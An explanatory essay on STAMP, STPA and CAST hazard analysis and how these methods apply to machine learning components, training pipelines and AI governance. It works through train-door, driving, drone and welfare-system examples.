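# Applying STPA and CAST to Machine Learning Systems

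## STAMP, STPA and CAST: the ideas and the steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) are safety engineering methods. Engineers use STPA to find the ways a system could cause harm before it does so. Investigators use CAST after an accident to explain how it happened. Both methods are based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an account of why accidents happen that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out at length in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). According to STAMP, accidents happen when the controls on a system do not keep its behaviour within safe limits. These controls can include relief valves, software, pilots, maintenance schedules and regulators.

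Leveson developed these methods for aircraft, chemical plants and other engineered systems. Analysts have since tried them on machine learning components, applications built around language models, and the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Readers need some vocabulary and an understanding of the steps to follow those attempts, and both are easiest to learn from a system without machine learning.

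### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers have traditionally described an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts under pressure, and fragments injure someone. Engineers try to prevent such an accident by breaking the chain, such as by using stronger metal or putting a barrier around the tank.

The best-known technique built on this picture is fault tree analysis, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1961 for the Minuteman missile. The engineer starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of component failures that would produce it. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, reproduces an early example: a hot water tank ruptures if its relief valve does not lift and its temperature device fails to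 trigger the controller. If the two failures are independent, the engineer can calculate the probability of a rupture by multiplying their separate probabilities.

That independence often does not hold. Thomas notes that the Fukushima plant lost its outside power supply and its diesel generators to the same cause, so multiplying two small probabilities would have given a figure that was far too low. The more basic objection is that accidents can happen without any failure. The STPA Handbook, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), gives several examples, the clearest of which is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft slowed its descent with engines, which its software had to shut down at the moment of landing. Sensors on the legs detected touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this but had left it out of the software requirements. The software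 was running earlier than planned, because its developers wanted to spread the load on the processor, so it registered the false signals as a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. No component had failed, since the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

A less serious case from the same handbook involves car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the ferries moved with these cars parked on board, the devices worked as designed and disabled the cars, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

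Leveson and Thomas trace the problem to decomposition, which means analysing each part alone and then adding up the results. This works if parts behave the same alone as they do together, feedback loops do not matter, and analysts can study interactions in pairs. They accept that older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software and people do not. Software does not wear out, so a "failure rate" for it has no clear meaning. Thomas argues that a software error is either known, in which case someone should fix it, or unknown, in which case any probability is a guess. Fault trees also classify a person's action only as right or wrong, which leaves out why the action seemed sensible.

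STAMP treats component failure as one cause of accidents among several, along with flawed requirements, unsafe interactions between working parts, poor management decisions and weak oversight. Leveson writes in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* that under STAMP all accidents have the same root cause, which is that the controls were inadequate to prevent them. The drawback of such breadth is that it is hard to see what accident could count against the claim. The handbook describes STAMP as a set of assumptions, so the practical test is whether methods built on it lead analysts to causes they would otherwise miss, as its designers say they do.

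### The control loop

The basic unit of STAMP is the feedback control loop. In a heating system, for example, the thermostat is the *controller*, and the room and its heater are the *controlled process*, which the controller acts on. Switching the heater on is a *control action*, and the temperature reading the thermostat receives is *feedback*. The controller uses this feedback to form a *process model*, its estimate of the current state of the process ("the room is at 17 degrees"). A *control algorithm* then selects the action ("below 20, switch the heater on").

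A human controller also has a process model, usually called a mental model, and a control algorithm, usually called procedures or decision rules. Many accidents begin when the process model does not match the real state of the process. The Mars lander's process model indicated that the spacecraft had landed while it was still in the air. In a chemical plant, an operator may believe a reactor's pressure is safe when it is in the danger zone.

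Feedback keeps the process model up to date, and when it is missing, the result can look like somebody's clumsiness. Leveson and Thomas report a case from the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the rudder pedals of a flight simulator that used the same pedals as the real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, and without that cue the pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. The best remedy was to change the simulator's software, rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

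Real systems contain many control loops, which STPA arranges in a layered diagram called the *control structure*. Authority runs from top to bottom, with downward arrows for control actions and upward arrows for feedback. In aviation, air traffic control directs the flight crew, the crew directs the aircraft's automation, and the automation directs the engines and control surfaces. A box in the middle is both a controller and a controlled process. The automation, for example, controls the engines and is controlled by the crew. The diagram can continue upward through the airline's management to the regulator and the legislature, with laws, standards and budgets as control actions and inspection and accident reports as feedback.

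Two points about this diagram often confuse beginners. First, an arrow from one box to another shows that a channel for commands exists, not that anyone will obey them. Second, influence is not the same as control. A pilot who declares an emergency will certainly get a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it, so the declaration counts as feedback. Leveson and Thomas add that such mistakes rarely do much damage, because an analyst who has labelled a command as feedback will still find the same problem when looking at late or missing feedback.

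Drawing the diagram can expose faults before any further analysis. An analyst may find a controller that must make a decision without the information it needs, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine without being able to detect the conflict.

### STPA on a set of train doors

STPA has four steps. Thomas introduces them using a train's automatic doors, an example that works well because everyone knows what the doors are supposed to do.

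The analyst begins with losses and hazards. A *loss* is any outcome that the stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury are the usual ones, but the stakeholders may add damage to property, leaked data or a ruined reputation. Thomas considers three for the doors: a person falls out of the train, a closing door hits someone, or people are trapped inside during an emergency. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. Thomas lists three of these as well:

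- the doors close on a person in the doorway;
- the doors open when the train is not in a station, or is not aligned with the platform;
- passengers or staff are unable to get out during an emergency.

STPA distinguishes hazards from losses because a designer can control a hazard but not everything that determines whether it leads to a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control, so the release is the hazard to work on. Similarly, doors that open on a moving train are a hazard even if nobody is standing near them.

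Inverting each hazard gives a *safety constraint*, a condition the system must satisfy to avoid the hazard. The second hazard on Thomas's list becomes the constraint that the doors must not open unless the train is in a station and aligned with the platform. Writing out the constraints can reveal conflicts while the system is still being designed. If a fire breaks out while the train is stopped in a tunnel, the door constraint keeps the doors shut, but the constraint from the third hazard requires that people can leave. The designers have to decide which constraint takes priority and when. They might allow the doors to open away from a platform only if the train is stationary and the crew has declared an emergency.

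The next step is to model the control structure. A simple version for the doors has the driver at the top, a door controller in the middle and the motorised doors at the bottom. The driver requests that the doors open or close, and the door controller checks the request and commands the motors. To decide what feedback the door controller needs, the analyst works backwards from its responsibilities. If it must open the doors only at a platform, its process model has to include whether the train has stopped and where it is, so it needs speed and position signals. If it must not crush anyone, it needs to detect obstructions.

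The analyst then uses the diagram to go through every control action and look for the conditions that would make it unsafe. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four types, and the table gives an example of each.

| Type | Example for the door controller | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not provide the action | It does not command "open" when the train has stopped and passengers must evacuate | People cannot get out |
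| The controller provides the action | It commands "open" while the train is travelling between stations | Doors open away from a platform |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | It commands "close" before the last passenger has cleared the doorway | Doors close on a person |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps driving the doors shut after they have met a person | Doors close on a person |

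The last type applies only to actions that have a duration. If "close" were a single pulse instead of a continuous push, the analyst would classify the same danger under timing.

Each entry must state the context, because commanding the doors to open is unsafe only in certain conditions. The context must also describe the true state of the world. "Commands 'open' while the train is moving" is a proper entry, but "commands 'open' when it wrongly registers the train as stopped" mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause, and causes belong to the next step. The analyst includes an entry even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case, in which the safeguard does not work. Each entry then yields a constraint on that controller, such as "the door controller must not command 'open' while the train is moving."

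Leveson and Thomas assert that the four types are provably complete. Even if they are right, this doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find every unsafe case. An analyst can see from the list that providing "open" can be unsafe, but still has to think of the circumstances, such as when the train is moving, has stopped a carriage short of the platform, or is at a platform that is on fire.

The fourth step is to identify *loss scenarios*, which describe how an unsafe control action could occur or how a safe one could fail to reach the process as intended. The handbook lists four possible causes of an unsafe control action: a physical failure of the controller, a flawed control algorithm, an unsafe instruction from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality. A faulty process model usually results from feedback that is wrong, late or missing, or that the controller receives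 correctly but misinterprets.

Train doors could open while the train is moving if the door controller gets its speed signal from the wheels. When the train brakes on a wet rail, the wheels can lock and slide. The sensor correctly registers that they are not turning, so the controller's process model changes to "stopped". If the driver, expecting to be stationary by now, has already pressed the button, the doors open while the train is still sliding towards the platform. Leveson and Thomas describe the same effect for aircraft, where locked wheels produce a true but misleading reading of zero speed. As with the Mars lander, nothing in this scenario has broken. The resulting design requirement is that the door controller must have evidence of motion that does not depend on the wheels.

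The second kind of scenario covers commands that go wrong after the controller has sent them. The door controller may correctly command "open" in an evacuation, but the doors may stay shut because the motors have lost power or the frame has buckled. To extend the analysis to security, the analyst also considers at each point whether an adversary has forged, blocked or altered the signal.

Leveson and Thomas warn against listing causes such as "speed sensor fails" on their own. Such a list doesn't show how several ordinary conditions combine (here a wet rail, a sliding wheel and an early press of the button), and it leads the analyst back to examining components one at a time.

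The output is a set of requirements, each traceable through a scenario and an unsafe control action to the losses it is meant to prevent. It does not include probabilities. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This helps engineers put a finding that could lead to deaths ahead of one that could only cause a delay, but it helps much less when fifty findings all lead to loss of life and the engineers have time to deal with ten.

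### CAST after an accident

CAST uses the same diagram in the other direction. The investigator draws the control structure as it stood at the time of the loss and then works upward from the physical event. Leveson gives the steps in this order:

1. At the bottom of the structure, identify the failures and unsafe interactions in the physical process, together with the physical controls that should have prevented the loss, and ask why those controls were not effective.
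2. Move up one controller at a time. For each, establish its responsibilities for preventing the loss, the unsafe actions it took or the necessary ones it omitted, and the reasons, including flaws in its process model and the circumstances it was working in.
3. Look at what affected the whole structure: safety culture, the handling of safety information, communication and coordination between controllers, and changes over time.
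4. Recommend changes to the controls. These often involve feedback that was missing.

The number of steps varies between accounts. MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015), which applies CAST to a security case at the retailer TJX, lists more steps and treats the events just before the loss separately, but it works up through the control structure in the same way.

CAST differs from an ordinary inquiry mainly in its second step. Leveson assumes that, with rare exceptions, people do not do things they expect to end in an accident. When an action looks foolish afterwards, the investigator therefore has to find out why it made sense at the time. Phrases such as "she should have" are a warning sign that the investigator is judging the person by what only the accident revealed. A good example in Thomas's report is the 2005 explosion at Texas City, where operators vented hydrocarbons into the open air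 instead of following the standard release procedure. Their supervisors advocated this because it made the start-up much faster, and it had worked many times before. Disciplining the operators would not have removed these reasons for taking the shortcut.

In the train door example, the question can lead from the door controller up to management. Suppose a passenger falls from the sliding train. The controller opened the doors because its process model showed the train as stopped. The driver pressed the button early because the timetable allowed very little time at each platform. The managers who wrote the timetable received daily figures on late trains but none on early door requests, so the timetable seemed to them to be working. Each decision is understandable, and a recommendation that addressed only the driver would have missed the controller's process model and the managers' timetable.

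CAST requires a lot of information that investigators often cannot get. Leveson's own example is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. She worked from the Dutch Safety Board's official report after the investigation had closed, and could no longer get much of the information she needed. Where facts were missing, she listed questions the investigators could have asked. Such questions are useful to the next investigator but do not explain the accident, and anyone who applies CAST to public documents alone can expect to be left with many of them.

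### Handbooks and standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, dates STAMP to 2004 and notes the influence of the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. The STPA Handbook appeared in March 2018 as a free tutorial. Leveson's *CAST Handbook: How to Learn More from Incidents and Accidents* followed in 2019.

Institutions have since taken up STPA in particular. In January 2024, ICAO's Safety Management Panel issued *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)*, which presents STPA as a complement to the safety management systems that aviation organisations already run. The guidance recommends STPA for planning by teams from many departments, not for quick decisions during an emergency. It also cautions that STPA does not prescribe how to quantify or mitigate the risks it identifies. In March 2025, SAE International, which writes engineering standards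 for the vehicle and aerospace industries, published J3307, a standard for STPA.

These institutions do not all use the terms in the same way. ICAO's safety rules define a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to contribute to an accident, which would include bad weather. In STPA, a hazard must be a state of the system itself, such as an aircraft flying into a storm.

All these texts grew out of systems whose rules people wrote. Thomas stated in 2012 that software always behaves exactly as written, and that its process model is usually stored in the program's variables. An engineer who doubts the train's door controller can open the code, find the variable that stands for "train stopped", and read the rule that uses it. If a camera and a neural network determine whether the doorway is clear, the engineer may find no such variable and no line of code to correct. The network is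 a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody wrote its rule for telling a passenger from a shadow. The hazard is the same, since the doors can still close on a person. What changes in the rest of the analysis when a controller has learned its behaviour from data?

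## Where a learned component sits in the control loop

Drawing the control structure is the first step that changes when a system has a learned component. An analyst can place a hand-written door controller from its specification. A neural network is harder to place because engineers can use one to operate a machine, describe the surroundings to another program, or advise a person. During training, engineers are trying to control the network itself. An analyst using STPA examines only what is on the diagram, so the role they give the network determines much of what they can find.

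### Four possible roles

A driving policy is a clear example of a learned *controller*. It takes in data from cameras and other sensors and outputs steering, acceleration and braking commands. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *UniSTPA*, analysed such a system for motorway driving. In their diagram of the finished car, the trained model sits where the door controller does on the train, with the steering and brakes below it and the car's motion coming back as feedback. The analyst can go through the model's commands one at a time and ask, for example, what happens if it does not brake when the car ahead stops. The model's internals are harder to analyse. In STPA, every controller is expected to have a process model and a control algorithm, but training spreads both across the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output. A language model that acts through tools can also be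 a controller. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists language model agents as possible controllers alongside people, teams and ordinary programs.

A pedestrian detector instead acts as a sensor or *state estimator*. It issues no commands but sends its output to a planning program that controls the brakes, so on the diagram that output is feedback, and a missed pedestrian becomes a flaw in the planner's process model. Molloy (2022) points out that the decision-making part of an autonomous system has to treat perception output as true because it has no other source to check it against. A correct decision algorithm can therefore still produce unsafe behaviour, as the Mars lander's software did.

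In a paper listed in the SAFECOMP (2022) conference programme, Acar Celik and colleagues used STPA to derive safety requirements for a learned perception component in cars. According to *System-Theoretic Process Analysis for AI-Based Systems* (Zimmermann, 2022), they considered two cases especially relevant: the controller gets wrong feedback from the component containing the network, or it gets no feedback when it needs it.

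The STPA step that identifies unsafe control actions does not examine feedback, so errors in a detector that supplies feedback do not appear until the analyst writes loss scenarios. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) applies the four types of unsafe control action to feedback as well. The detector then has its own entries, such as reporting a clear road when someone is on it, or reporting the person too late for the car to stop.

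A network can also be an *adviser* to a human controller. Suppose a hospital uses one to flag brain scans that may show bleeding, and a radiologist then reads the scan and decides what to do. The alert is feedback here too, since the network has no authority over the radiologist. Unlike the planning program, the radiologist can look at the scan and disagree. The radiologist's process model has to include both the patient's state and how far to trust the alert, and the analyst can ask what happens when staff have learned to ignore the alerts after months of false alarms.

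Zimmermann's thesis gives an example of an adviser in driving, using openpilot, an open-source driver assistance program from Comma AI. One of openpilot's networks uses images of the driver to estimate which way the head is turned and whether the eyes are closed, and openpilot warns a driver who is not paying attention. Zimmermann modelled the warning as a control action on the driver and described six ways it could be unsafe, including an alarm that distracts an attentive driver and one that stops while the driver is still looking away.

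The warning should count as feedback under the handbook's distinction between influence and control. Zimmermann's choice was still useful in practice because it made her go through all the ways a warning can go wrong. Openpilot also locks out drivers who have been distracted for a long time, which is a control action under any definition.

Finally, the model can be the *controlled process*. This is its natural role during training, when developers act on it and receive test results as feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, give the standard objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward:

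$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \mid \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The policy $\pi$ is learned, but a developer writes the rule that produces $r_t$. If that rule has no penalty for flying close to a tree, the objective does not discourage doing so. Choosing the reward is therefore a control action, which the developer can get wrong or leave incomplete.

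A deployed model can also be a controlled process. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA encourages analysts to include human oversight and government regulation among the controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes, for example, the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If they fall behind, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen them or restrict what the model may do. The most important feedback in this structure is a measurement of the model's capabilities. An analyst who drew the model only as the controller of a car would have no reason to include that measurement.

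The network that monitors the train's doorway could have any of these roles, depending on how the engineers use it and which stage of its life cycle the analyst is studying.

| Role of the doorway network | What it sends and receives | A problem this diagram brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Receives images; sends "open" and "close" to the motors | It commands "close" while a passenger is in the doorway |
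| State estimator | Receives images; sends "doorway clear" to the door controller | The door controller has no second source to check a false "clear" |
| Adviser | Receives images; lights a warning lamp for the driver | The driver ignores the lamp after many false warnings |
| Controlled process | Receives training images and updates from its developer; returns test results | The developer approves it on tests that include no passengers in dark clothing |

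One component can have several roles at once. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes controllers and controlled processes at multiple levels of the same structure. For example, an agent that edits files controls those files and is also a controlled process for the program that monitors it.

A learned component's role also depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. In openpilot, one program runs the driver-monitoring network and another decides whether to give a warning. If Zimmermann had drawn them separately, the network would have been a state estimator. The choice of boundary matters more in her analysis of braking. She attributes all six unsafe versions of the brake command to a central program that collects results from the other parts and passes them to the car. She lists the program that runs the main driving network as a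 controller responsible for calculating the braking, but none of her tables of unsafe control actions covers it. An engineer who relied on those tables could start looking for a braking fault in the wrong program.

### The literature up to 2023

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys earlier attempts to apply STPA to systems with learned parts. Their search returned 144 papers. They dropped those that mentioned STPA only in passing, which left 59, then removed duplicates and papers that did not combine STPA with learning as a single topic, which left 31, published between 2015 and 2023.

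Of these 31 papers, 11 deal with road vehicles, six with mobile or collaborative robots and five with ships. The rest cover other systems, including a crane, small drones, a smart television and an e-health system. Seventeen papers modified STPA or combined it with another method, such as fault tree analysis. All 31 produced safety requirements, and four also produced test cases.

Qi and colleagues found two gaps in the 31 papers. First, 29 modelled only the system in operation, and just two also modelled its development. Information about failures in operation is normally enough to find the cause in a conventional system, but a learned system may fail because of its data, training or network architecture, and observing the failure may not reveal this. Second, every paper treated the learned part as a single component, without analysing its internal parts.

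The survey's search terms included robotics and autonomous systems as well as machine learning, which partly explains why vehicles and robots dominate the results. The results table has no column for whether the learned component was a controller, a sensor or an adviser, so it can't show which role analysts usually chose. The survey also leaves out the perception analysis by Acar Celik and colleagues and the 2022 analysis that applied the unsafe types to feedback, both of which dealt directly with neural networks. The only listed paper involving a language model used ChatGPT to help carry out an STPA.

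The survey by Qi and colleagues describes the field as it stood in 2023. Since then, researchers have done more to add the missing development process to the control diagram than to model the inside of the network. Kou and colleagues extended the diagram to five stages, from gathering information to deployment, and only three of their 14 sample unsafe control actions belong to the deployed car. They also divided the driving model into modules, but not into individual layers. They overlook DeepSTPA, the STPA variant that Qi and colleagues proposed in the same paper as their survey, when they write that all current methods treat deep learning models as closed boxes. Other recent work has moved to language model agents and the most capable AI models, where the model's role as the controlled process is more important than it was for cars and ships.

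### DeepSTPA

DeepSTPA keeps the usual STPA steps and mainly changes the control structure, which it extends in two directions. Horizontally, it shows the four stages of a learned model's life cycle: data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. Developers are the controllers at these stages, and their design decisions are control actions. Arrows connect the stages, so an analyst who finds a problem in the deployed system can trace it back to the decision that caused it. Vertically, it divides the single box for the network into layers and shows how each layer processes its input and passes the result to the next.

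Qi and colleagues demonstrated this on automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when the driver reacts too slowly or not at all. The version they analysed uses a deep Q-network, which estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, for each available action. The system normally selects the action with the highest estimate. Because the network learns by trial and error, the data preparation stage becomes "environment preparation", in which developers build the simulated scenarios and write the reward function.

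The paper gives five example unsafe control actions:

- the developer designs an incomplete reward function;
- the developer chooses the wrong hyperparameters (the settings that govern training);
- the braking component does not provide the correct action signal;
- a convolutional layer, which scans the image through a small moving window, has too large a window or moves it in steps that are too big, so it extracts too little information;
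- there is a gap between the network's estimated Q value and the true maximum.

An analyst using plain STPA would easily find the missing action signal. The entries about the developer come from the added development loops, and those about the convolutional layer and the Q values come from dividing the network into layers. Qi and colleagues then trace the gap in Q values to possible causes, including poor performance on unfamiliar data and rewards that are too rare during training. Their requirements include more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and using known ones, and extra intermediate rewards. These are sensible requirements for training almost any network of this type, but none addresses a particular braking situation.

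The DeepSTPA paper rates its method against plain STPA on six attributes, using an earlier STPA of emergency braking by other researchers as the baseline. In its ratings, plain STPA identified hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA did so "comprehensively". DeepSTPA also covered the development phase and included the model itself among the sources of hazards, but its time, cost and difficulty were "high" instead of "low".

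This is weak evidence that DeepSTPA is more effective. Qi and colleagues assigned the ratings themselves and reported no hazard counts for either method. The two analyses also covered different systems. The baseline covered a minimal arrangement of sensors, controller and actuators, while the new analysis covered a specific learned agent. Qi and colleagues explain the improvement mainly by saying that a diagram with more control actions yields more unsafe ones, but that would be true of any enlarged diagram, whether or not the added entries helped prevent a collision.

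### Opening the network or leaving it closed

The best reason to look inside a network is to find out what engineers need to fix. They can't work that out from knowing only that a car may not brake for debris. Kou and colleagues trace the poor detection of small obstacles to three possible causes: too few examples in the training data, poor labelling, and a network architecture that extracts too little from small moving objects. They call for a dedicated dataset with labelling standards and an architecture that can pick out features at several scales, which are tasks a manager can assign. However, two of the three causes are about data, and an analyst could find them without looking inside the network by adding the development process to the diagram.

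Treating layers as controllers is harder to justify, because a layer lacks the responsibilities, the model of the process below it and the choice of actions that a controller has in STPA. Training adjusts all the layers together towards one overall objective, and nobody assigns a particular layer its own responsibility. In a simple network, signals also travel in only one direction during operation, so there is no feedback between layers and no control loop to examine.

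The two entries about layers in DeepSTPA's braking example show the difficulty. Suppose the true Q values are 10 for braking and 6 for coasting. If the network estimates 7 and 3, both values are wrong but the car still brakes. If it estimates 7 and 8, the car coasts. A gap between estimated and true values is dangerous only when it changes which action has the highest value, so the entry about this gap describes a possible cause of an unsafe action. The handbook puts causes in the loss scenarios. The size of a convolutional layer's window is also a cause, and it stays the same in every situation the car meets.

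The analyst can keep most of the useful content by rewriting the entry with the developer as the controller: "The developer specifies steps too large to detect a pedestrian at braking distance." This version has a controller, an action and a context, and someone can test whether the steps are too large and change them. The layer still belongs in the analysis, but as part of the explanation of why the car failed to brake.

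Senczyszyn and colleagues divide up the network's task rather than the network itself. They trained a simulated delivery drone for 20 million steps to fly through a forest and land. Its policy turns observations directly into actions, without separate modules for navigation and steering. They split the mission into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and identified unsafe control actions for obstacle avoidance. They then tested the policy in that phase under different conditions to look for loss scenarios.

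In calm air, the drone got past a single tree on all 20 attempts. It succeeded 95% of the time in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, it succeeded 90% of the time. On the calm flights past the single tree, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the permitted 0.25 metres. In STPA terms, the hazard occurred without causing a loss, so it did not lower the success rate.

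The team could act on these test results without any knowledge of the layers. They concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like the one in training, and they planned further training in wind. Their limit looks generous, since one flight in twenty failed at the top of that range. The team could see that the drone reacted too weakly or too strongly in the wind, but they could not tell whether the cause was a wrong estimate of the tree's position or a poor choice of response. They acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have little insight into causes. They did not report whether the additional training worked.

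The case for opening a network is stronger when its designers built boundaries into it. The driving models that Kou and colleagues studied have separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them, even though developers train the modules together. Each module has a stated function, and an engineer can record its output and compare it with the actual road. In one of Kou and colleagues' loss scenarios, a delay between modules leaves the car with outdated predictions of other drivers' lane changes. Someone testing the whole model might only notice that the car braked late. The drone's policy has no such boundaries, so the analyst of a system like that can only divide up the task and test the behaviour. Zimmermann came to a similar view after analysing openpilot. She found that STPA identified the obvious, generic weaknesses of its networks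 but was unsuitable for checking whether errors occur inside them, and she suggested supplementing STPA with runtime monitoring and black-box assessment.

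## The development process as a control structure

People choose the images a neural network learns from, the errors that training penalises and the date it goes into service, even though they do not write its rules. Whoever makes each choice has authority over the next stage of the work, so an analyst can draw the development process with the same arrows as the train doors. Leveson and Thomas's handbook has a chapter on organisational and social analysis, so STPA already included managers and regulators. They matter more when a component learns its behaviour, because their decisions help to produce that behaviour as well as supervise it. The row of development stages in DeepSTPA is one part of this larger control structure.

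### The layers from regulator to user

Suppose a rail company is building the network that reports whether a train's doorway is clear. A *product owner* decides what the network must do and when it is ready. The table lists the main links from the top down.

| Controller | Controlled process | Control action | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Company executives | Safety rules; permission to operate | Accident reports; inspection findings |
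| Executives | Product owner | Budget, deadline and limits on risk | Progress and risk reports |
| Product owner | Data team | Data specification: which stations, seasons and kinds of passenger the images must cover | Number of images of each kind; labelling errors |
| Product owner | Training team | Training objective: how much worse a missed passenger is than a false alarm | Results on images held back from training |
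| Product owner | Evaluators | Test plan | Test results |
| Product owner | Deployed network | Release, restriction or withdrawal | Drift monitoring; drivers' reports; complaints |
| Driver | Train doors | Override | View of the doorway; door lamp |

Drift monitoring means comparing the images and outputs in service with those from testing, to see whether conditions have changed.

The four types of unsafe control action apply to a data specification much as they do to a door command. The product owner may never ask for images of passengers in dark clothing, or may ask after the data team has finished filming. The product owner may also make a harmful request, such as asking the team to remove all blurred images when the train cameras often produce them. The consequences appear much later than those of a bad door command, and in a different part of the company.

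The evaluators' place on the diagram depends on their authority. If they can refuse a release, they control the product owner at that point. If they can only send a report, the report is feedback, and the product owner can release the network despite their objections. The driver is near the bottom of the company's hierarchy but has authority over the doors when they close. Passengers have no authority over anything in the table, so their complaints are feedback, which is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

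*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to Avola, a program that caseworkers in a Dutch city use to assess welfare claims. The study examined the path of a complaint, among other subjects. Avola follows rules that people wrote from the law, so it isn't machine learning, but a complaint about a learned model would pass through the same offices. The city sends complaints back to the caseworker responsible for the case. Avola sends incident reports to the company that built it, but a participant from a civil society organisation could not tell whether these described individual cases or were only technical logs. The city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights gave no error rate.

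The researchers used this to construct a loss scenario in which staff handle each complaint separately, nobody adds them up, and so nobody asks the developer to correct an error that affects many people. They showed that the city's documents did not rule this out, but not that it had happened.

### How far out to draw the boundary

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) argues that a control structure limited to the model and the team that trains it would leave out many of the causes of harm. He gives the example of predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Developers may correct a measurable bias in the forecasts, but police officers still decide where to patrol and whom to arrest. If they concentrate on neighbourhoods they already police heavily, they make more arrests there, and those arrests become data for the next version of the model.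 These data reflect past police decisions as well as crime, and a fairness test on the model's output can't separate the two.

Dobbe draws the boundary around the conditions that contribute to harm and that designers have some control over, because designers can turn those into requirements. Other conditions are outside the designers' control, so the analysis must also cover the institutions around the system and make someone there responsible for them. For control to be adequate, Dobbe writes, the controller needs a goal that includes the safety constraints, a means of affecting the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves.

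Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that officials had used a risk classification system. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards and did not represent what a false accusation would do to a family. If its designers had included the effect on a family's finances and health in the process model, they could have derived constraints against unjustified accusations, along with a proper route of appeal.

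Dobbe says that analysts would "naturally" have identified these hazards if they had modelled the human side. That claim is easier to believe in hindsight. Officials who gave little thought to innocent families when they designed the policy could also have left those families off the diagram. The example shows what analysts can find with a wide boundary, but Dobbe offers no case in which analysts drew one beforehand and prevented the harm.

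Researchers also differ in how much they include in the control structure. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* proposes separate control loops for design, development, deployment, operation, updates and decommissioning, but analyses only operation. It cites Elif Ayvali's *Beyond Alignment* (March 2025) as a demonstration of STPA during AI development. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* draws its boundary around an entire frontier AI company. In public administration, de Troya and colleagues trace the control structure from the caseworker up to the Dutch Senate, and they cite Delfos and co-authors (2024) as part of the same move towards system safety.

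### Fast loops and slow loops

Some control loops in the rail company's structure take a second and others take months. A driver who sees the doors closing on someone can reopen them immediately, but retraining the network requires new images, labels, a training run, tests and approval. A controller in a slow loop can choose the right action and still apply it after the situation it was meant for has passed.

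Suppose the company's trains close their doors 20,000 times a day. The network outputs "clear" when someone is in the doorway about once every million closings, or once every 50 days. On 1 October, the station owner installs new platform lamps that cast hard shadows into the doorways, and the error rate rises tenfold, to about one every five days.

The product owner learns of the problem on 31 October from passengers' complaints in a monthly report, after about six errors. The data team takes three weeks to film and label doorways under the new lamps. The training team takes another week and the evaluators take two. The corrected network enters service on 12 December, 72 days after the change. By then the uncorrected network has made about 14 errors, compared with one or two over the same length of time under the old lamps.

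Nobody in this example ignored a warning. If the evaluators had repeated their tests in October, they might have found nothing wrong, because they had recorded their test images under the old lamps. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a loss scenario of this kind, in which the controller assumes the training conditions still hold and monitoring does not detect the change. The correction may also be out of date when it arrives, because the data team filmed in November and passengers wear heavier coats in December.

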